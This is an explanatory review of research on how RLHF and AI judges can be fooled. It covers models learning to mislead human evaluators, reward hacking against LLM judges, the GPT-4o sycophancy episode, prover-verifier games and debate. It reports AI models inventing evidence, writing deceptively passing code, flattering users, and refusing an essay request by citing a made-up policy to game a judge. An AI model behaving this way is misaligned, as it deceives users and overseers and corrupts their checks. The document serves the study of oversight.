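Each reading question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. A model based on Llama-2-7B chose an answer and argued for it. The researchers trained one version against a reward model built for this task from 8,525 human judgements of such arguments. They trained another against a general reward model built from 38,716 preferences recorded on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' responses.

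For programming, Wen and colleagues trained a model based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B to write Python solutions to difficult problems. They had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs in a pilot study. Evaluators relied heavily on simple tests of their own, writing 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, about 34 per problem.

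Thirty-five experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten university students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and none of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after training. Each comparison used 250 questions.

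| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's accuracy barely changed. With the general reward model, it was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, no better than guessing between two answers. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase in evaluators' errors. After training against the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

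The evaluators put in as much effort as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. But three minutes is far too short to read a 5,000-token passage properly, so readers had to rely partly on the model's argument. The results may not apply to people with more time.

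Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended on actual correctness, and had people evaluate the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than the training method, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model invented better evidence, while the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one answer about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong choice with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". The trained model also quoted real fragments of a passage selectively and argued more consistently. The original sometimes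 began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Evaluators recognized that the original model's program was wrong but accepted the trained model's. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, and evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to depend on their own tests. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious risks that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

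Wen and colleagues then tried a detection method that had worked well on planted deception. Other researchers had trained a model, called a sleeper agent, to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions. A probe of that model's internal activity separated its flawed programs from its good ones, scoring 99.3% on a measure where 50% is chance. A similar probe did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained programming model, even after Wen's team tried to improve it.

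A possible reason is that the sleeper agent has two modes of behaviour, which may differ clearly internally, while RLHF may have changed how the model writes all its programs, right or wrong. Wen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their result is a reason not to assume that a detector for planted deception will catch misleading outputs that arise in training.

### One check as the target, the other fooled by transfer

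Training optimised the models' outputs against an automatic check, and those outputs also fooled people, even though people's verdicts on them were never used in training. So a process with access to only one check, unlike a search that learns from both, can still weaken the other.

Wen and colleagues did not report a joint false acceptance rate. For the reading task, they reported no item-by-item comparison between the reward models and the evaluators. For programming, they reported a correlation of 0.59 between the reward and people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. Both correlations cover correct and incorrect programs together, so neither is the φ that the joint failure formula requires.

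We can still infer that people were more likely to accept a wrong program if it passed the two tests. People's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with actual correctness, but 0.59 with the test results. If people and the tests agreed only because both tended to accept correct programs, the correlation between them would be 0.49 multiplied by the tests' own correlation with correctness, which could not exceed 0.49. Correct programs always pass the two tests, so the extra agreement must come from the wrong ones. The two checks therefore shared a weakness, which is unsurprising because the researchers designed the reward to imitate the evaluators' habits.

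As with the strongest image generator, the correlation hardly matters if one check accepts nearly everything. Suppose 90% of the trained model's wrong programs passed the two tests. Since people accepted 47.9%, the Fréchet bounds imply that both checks would accept between 37.9% and 47.9% of the wrong programs, whatever the value of φ. The person would then be almost the only working check, and Wen and colleagues found that this check had also become weaker.

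### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll made the main challenge to the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They had planned to build on the work but noticed that the trained reading models almost always chose the same letter. About 98% of a model's answers were "A" in some runs and "B" in others.

The cause was in the code. The reward models never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded plausible. The language model received only about the first 480 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, it said no for 88.6% of the training set. The language model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward did not favour finding it. Inventing evidence was one of the few ways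 left to improve its score.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also revised the reward model's instructions and switched to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts. They had Llama reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

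Chandna and colleagues ran no human evaluation, so in the version without full passages, wrong answers could still have become more convincing to people even though accuracy did not fall. They also did not repeat the experiments with the task-specific reward model or the programming task. The code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

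*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that popular training software often shortens texts, and that withholding the passage imitated people who have no time to check a long source. They had not prompted the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They also called the work a "model organism", a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. A commenter objected that the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice.

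The critics have the better case that the reading experiment was atypical. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally let the model read the text, and the rerun suggests that a model may learn to answer correctly when it can. The size of the original effect is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. But the human results still stand, because the evaluators had the passages and still accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. This makes the experiment useful evidence about an AI verifier that lacks the facts it would need to detect a falsehood.

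*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating. In a marketplace test, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements used to mislead. Satisfaction ratings don't measure whether evaluators judged an answer to be true, so this is weaker evidence of false acceptance than Wen and colleagues' results.

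### Reasoning models as judges

Developers increasingly use reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, to judge outputs during training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared these models with judges that give a score immediately.

Researchers treated one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores it gave responses, from 0 to 9. They then trained three language models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

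Most of the language models trained against a judge without reasoning eventually earned the highest possible score from that judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and penalising a model for straying from its starting point did not prevent it.

Training against reasoning judges appeared to work much better, since the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too. But when the researchers read the outputs of a model based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found it had learned to refuse requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it claimed that a policy prohibited essays, invented its text, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. The large judge accepted the invented policy and gave the refusal a 9. Liu and colleagues had already told the judge to look out for manipulative outputs. They then rewrote the instructions to target this trick,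 but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored the Llama model at 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% there and 86.2% on difficult technical questions, almost level with OpenAI's o3. This second model made up user requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine.

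Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict the refusals. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a judge without reasoning reached 87.8, and the reasoning judge that led to the refusals reached 85.9. The refusal strategy emerged with judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When reasoning judges had learned from the scores alone, the trained models could not get high scores from gpt-oss-120b. One explanation is that copying the larger model's reasoning also copied its weaknesses, so outputs that fooled the small judge also fooled the large one.

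Liu and colleagues recruited no human raters. The only human check was their own reading of more than 100 outputs, in which they consistently found the refusal strategy. Someone who asks for an essay and receives a refusal would presumably notice, so these outputs are unlikely to fool both a person and the AI judge. The danger is greater when people see only the score, because a developer who chooses a model from the benchmark results would repeat the judge's mistake.

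### Fluent mistakes that several judges accept

Training against LLM judges can also produce ordinary-looking mistakes, which seem more likely to fool people. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. After training, the wrong answers it accepted were shorter and cleanly presented but had faulty arithmetic.

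Zhou had made the model answer without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. This matters because the gap between acceptance and accuracy depends on how many wrong answers there are. If a is the share of correct answers,

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − a × (share of correct answers rejected)

The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − a. When the model could reason and answered correctly about 84% of the time, the gap after training was only 8.6 percentage points.

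The wrong answers also fooled judges from other companies. In one run, the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers after training, and 55% passed all three. The Qwen and Gemma judges therefore caught almost none of the wrong answers that the Llama judge accepted. Correlated errors only partly explain why so many passed all three. Training had raised the error rates of all three judges, including the two it had not used, so about 47% would have passed even if the errors had been independent.

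*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports much the same pattern in small models trained against separate judges. With one judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Larger judges were harder to fool than smaller ones from the same family, but even the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end of training. In one of these answers, every step was correct until the model added up the pictures drawn by three children (5, 8 and 28) and gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

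In Wang's results, mistakes that fooled the weakest Qwen judge had little effect on a Llama judge, but mistakes that fooled stronger Qwen judges had some effect. Better judges may therefore leave fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be more likely to fool other judges. The evidence for this is thin, partly because the grading software misread some correct answers and marked them wrong.

Neither Zhou nor Wang reports any human verdicts. A person who redid the addition would catch the mistake about the pictures, but someone who only checked whether the solution looked sensible might not. Zhou found a similar difference in the model itself, which accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before judging the one it was given. Answering first protects a judge only on problems it can solve, because a judge that independently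 makes the same mistake will still accept the wrong answer.

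## Sycophantic answers and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an assistant correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user doubted this and asked if it was sure, the assistant apologised and changed its answer to India.

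A sycophantic answer agrees with a user who is wrong. This is a problem for oversight because the user is unlikely to reject a false answer that matches what they already believe. If developers then train a reward model on that user's ratings, this AI verifier may learn to accept the same answers.

### What raters and a reward model preferred

Sharma and colleagues first looked for sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. It correctly predicted 71.3% of those choices, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

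Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response the raters preferred. But the raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

The second test used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared three kinds of answer: a bare correction ("I don't think that's right"), a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. To make the sycophantic answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

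The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions, the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

Five crowd workers also compared the explained correction with the sycophantic answer for each misconception. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The workers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they were told not to look anything up. Their choices therefore show how well a false argument persuades an outsider, not how much people enjoy hearing that they are right. A user who already believed the claim would probably be easier to convince.

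People and the reward model thus did worse on the same kinds of question, a pattern that produces positive covariance in Eckhardt and Lee's model and its successor. Part of the reward model's decline may result from how Sharma and colleagues ranked difficulty, since they used the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. That doesn't explain the decline among people. The researchers did not report how often people and the reward model chose the same false answer. They also warned that some of the "misconceptions" may be true, and the hardest group includes the arguable claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease.

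Choosing from more answers did not solve the problem. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to deceive and had the Claude 2 reward model pick the best. About 75% of its picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer when one was available. So in roughly half of these cases, the reward model picked a false answer even though a truthful one was available.

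### How a reward model inherits the preference

A reward model learns which answers raters chose, but not why. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. If raters favour the agreeing answer, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and training a language model to raise that score can make it more sycophantic.

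Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. RLHF usually balances the reward against a penalty, with weight β, for straying from the starting model. If agreement is the only thing that affects the score, the ideal result of this training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by

(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

A model that initially agrees with 20% of false beliefs would then agree with 27% if β is 1, but 94% if β is 0.1. If raters had instead chosen the correction 60% of the time, the same training with β at 0.1 would reduce agreement to 0.4%. A slight preference among raters can greatly raise or lower agreement, though real rewards also depend on many other features.

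In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used an LLM to grade how strongly responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. Raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. Even if the raters made no mistakes, a reward model could learn from those cases to favor agreement, including with users who are wrong.

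People's preferences also varied with the setting. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge may therefore matter more than any general human preference for agreement.

Sycophancy also has sources other than human ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

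Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when challenged, but every later version did. Yang and colleagues found high rates even in the earliest versions, perhaps because such models are hard to test in conversation. Both results suggest that the example answers models learn to imitate before preference training are a cause. If other assistants trained on human ratings wrote some of those examples, people's preferences could still be an indirect cause.

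### What happened with GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the model's responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous". It gave more detail about the training and testing in a second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

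The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen without any signal becoming less accurate. Suppose, hypothetically, that the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the frank answer's combined score is 0.4 points higher. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.2 points higher.

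OpenAI then tested the update. Its offline evaluations, which test things like maths, coding, chat performance and personality on fixed datasets, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations required for release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

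OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful before the A/B test. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. So user approval influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then in the choice between candidates.

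The two sources differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. These accounts could both be true if that discussion was not part of the formal testing. But if the employees are right, the warning was specifically about sycophancy.

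Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B test results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the problem affected more than one update.

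### A check that failed and a check that was overruled

| Check | Result | Why it did not prevent the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | They did not specifically measure sycophancy |
| A/B test with users | Users liked the update | It measured approval, which training had also rewarded |
| Expert testers | Some thought the model felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |
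| Monitoring after release | Problem clear by Sunday | It came after the release |

The A/B test could not provide independent evidence about the new reward signal, because it partly measured thumbs ratings. If training teaches a model to earn more thumbs-ups, an A/B test that counts them will tend to show good results whether or not the answers have improved. The users in the test were a human check that failed, because they generally approved of the sycophantic answers.

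The offline evaluations failed because none of them specifically tested for sycophancy. The incident therefore doesn't show that the same flattery convinced both people and an AI verifier. OpenAI did not say which of its offline evaluations used a model as a judge.

The expert testers were there to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, and some of them noticed a problem that both had missed. OpenAI released the update despite their doubts because it gave the other results more weight. OpenAI might have prevented this by giving the testers a veto, but not by training them better.

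But a tester veto could also block harmless updates, and OpenAI has not published how often testers feel uneasy about those. A feeling that something is slightly off is also less definite than a rejection. OpenAI could reasonably have compromised by delaying the release to test for the suspected fault. The delay would have done little harm compared with releasing a faulty model to hundreds of millions of people.

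### Whether people still reward sycophancy

Sycophancy remains common. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 requests for advice to 102 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and versions of GPT-5.6. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, although this tendency showed no upward trend after 2024. In *FIGS* (2026), a test with longer conversations, Claude Fable 5.1 gave sycophantic answers in 49.2% of the relevant cases. A prompt that emphasised facts reduced this to 7.3%, but raised the model's failure rate from 1.8% to 12.8% in cases where some validation was appropriate.

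Several experiments suggest that people prefer the usual level of sycophancy to less of it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In two experiments from Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, even though it made them more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict.

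In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept wrong answers, its final accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with the model, they gave the accurate version lower average ratings for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). These discussions had no correct answers, so people were not knowingly choosing falsehoods, and they may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement.

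In two studies, making an assistant more sycophantic than usual did not raise its ratings. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary model and two versions told to be more agreeable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 people rated a more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The GPT-4o update is a possible exception, but it changed more than sycophancy, so the A/B results don't show that users liked the flattery itself.

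If people are used to a certain amount of agreement from a model, they may give lower ratings to a version that agrees less. A developer who relies on those ratings could then reject a more truthful model.

### Whether AI verifiers still reward it

Recent AI verifiers reward sycophancy too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. All five favored the user's answer more than 24% of the time, and the two worst did so 58% and 63% of the time. An attempt to remove the bias from the models' internal activity had side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

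Replacing human raters with an AI model doesn't necessarily help. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Google's Gemma to judge answers according to Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still scored sycophantic answers higher.

The instructions given to an LLM judge can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for sycophancy. They then trained a small Llama model against a judge using each set of criteria. The Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria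 favoured the opposite value.

That effect is modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked the 20 values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. The gap for the selected values was still growing when training stopped after 1,000 steps.

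## Training and debate that make errors easier for both checks to see

Wen and colleagues found that training a model against a flawed check made its wrong answers more convincing to people. But if a developer trains a model to write answers whose mistakes a weak AI verifier can spot, human overseers may also find those mistakes easier to spot.

### Solutions that a small model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested this idea on school maths problems with known answers. They first trained a large model only to get the answers right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those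 of a less heavily trained model.

The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover was rewarded for writing solutions that convinced the verifier, but they had to be correct when it played the "helpful" role and wrong when it played the "sneaky" role.

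Each round has two steps. The researchers first train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then train the prover against this verifier. Let V′ be the difference between the verifier's score for a solution and the average score in its batch. The prover's reward is

- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role
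- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative

A wrong solution that fools the verifier in one round becomes training data for the next verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find a new way to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium in an idealised version of the game, the helpful prover gives only correct solutions, and the verifier accepts these and rejects every wrong one. Training with real models is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium.

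In practice, verifiers much smaller than the prover became harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training separate attackers against each verifier, using three rewards. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all the attackers after the first round, for as long as the attacks ran. A smaller verifier remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attacker for several rounds. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and training with it produced solutions that were hard to read.

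### What people noticed

In the main human study, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Half of the solutions were correct. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems.

The evidence on deliberately wrong solutions is much weaker. People labelled a fairly high share of them correctly, but that share fell in later rounds. These results come from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, with a minute per solution. Tiredness could explain some of the decline, although practice should have raised the share. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

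The examples suggest why later solutions might be harder to catch. In an example from an early round, the prover speculates about the meaning of "lemonade" instead of solving the problem. In a later example, the problem involves two friends who need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The steps look sensible, but the solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the friends buy four gallons instead of three.

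There is good evidence that making solutions easier for a small model to check also helps people check them, and tentative evidence that solutions optimised to fool the model become better at fooling people. Neither result measures how often a person and the model both accept the same wrong solution. The main study averages accuracy over right and wrong solutions, so part of the improvement may come from people recognising correct solutions more easily.

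The reward for correctness seems to matter. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people's accuracy did not change significantly between rounds, though this result comes from the same pilot.

The method also reduces accuracy gains, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover achieved about half the accuracy gain that came from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by having one model solve the problem and training a second "translator" model to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. This made solutions more legible without reducing accuracy, but the evaluation included no human judges.

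### Debate and a single persuasive adviser

Debate gives the judge a second model with a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked human and LLM judges two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Two copies of a model that had read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

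In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it. The researchers assigned the model the wrong answer half the time.

Each question had one wrong answer, so every judge who made a mistake accepted that answer. The first two columns of the table follow from the published accuracies. The other three use the formulas for joint failure.

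| | People wrong | LLM judge wrong | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong at φ = 0.4 | Both wrong at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 40% | 52% | 21% | 31% | 40% |
| Consultancy | 22% | 46% | 10% | 18% | 22% |
| Debate | 12% | 24% | 3% | 8% | 12% |

Even if the LLM judge repeated every human mistake, both judges would be wrong on only 12% of questions after a debate, compared with the 21% expected without an adviser if their errors were independent. Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain, because a debate could make the two judges' errors more alike.

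Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model thought would be most convincing. This made LLM judges more accurate after debates and less accurate after consultancy. If wC is the chance that a judge believes a consultant who is right, and wI the chance that it believes one who is wrong, then

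accuracy = ½ × [wC + (1 − wI)]

Suppose extra persuasiveness raises wC from 80% to 85% and wI from 40% to 60%. Accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%, because the consultant arguing for the wrong answer gained more. In a debate both sides become more persuasive, so accuracy depends on which side gains more, and in these experiments the side with the right answer did.

That advantage probably depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. Their debaters had also received training that favours honesty, so deliberately deceptive models might behave differently. When people chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the debater with the right one had argued poorly.

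### Where a critic adds little

Debate helps less when the judge can already see everything the debaters can. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks, using only LLM judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. Judges also did better with debate than alone when only the debaters had the source text. On mathematics, logic and science questions without this difference in access, debate helped the judges little or not at all compared with answering alone, and the weakest judge did worse with it.

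Consultancy is easy to beat if the researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also analysed cases in which the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. On questions without a source text, the adviser chose correctly 84% of the time, but judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

A judge like this can look accurate while providing almost no protection. If it follows the adviser 90% of the time, whether the adviser is right or wrong, it is right on about 77% of questions but accepts 90% of the adviser's wrong answers. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing when the first model was wrong, but somewhat less accurate when it was right.

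*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate in which the critic was free to agree with the solver. The solver model answered a programming or logic problem, the critic said whether the solution was correct, and a weaker model gave the verdict. Debate improved the verdicts in three of five model pairings, compared with giving the judge only the solver's defence. In those three, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed roughly constant.

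In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also did much less checking of its own after seeing a critique, and summarised the critic's objections instead of testing them. This resembles automation bias in people. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique was about as useful as a full debate with rebuttals, so a developer could get most of the benefit without running the full debate. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds a mathematics task and concludes that a judge benefits only above a certain level of capability.

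### People who start with the wrong belief

Judges often have opinions before they hear any argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, half of them with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

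The consultancy average hides how much the results depended on which answer the consultant defended. The published results imply that people's accuracy fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant argued for the wrong answer and rose from 62% to 84% when it argued for the right one. A persuasive adviser is therefore useful only if something else ensures that it is right.

LLM judges scored 69.8% after debates, almost the same as people. They scored 78.5% when the researchers gave them personas that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These averages don't show whether people and models accepted the same false claims.

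*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference between people and models. The researchers recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim.

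People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate result is encouraging, but a group that starts at 41% would rise to about 50% just by guessing again. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

Results for LLM judges varied by model. Without added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who tests debate only with LLM judges could therefore overestimate or underestimate its effect on people.

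Combining several people's verdicts helped further. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by their confidence, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% before reading a debate to 65.3% after. Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy.

### Dividing a long checklist

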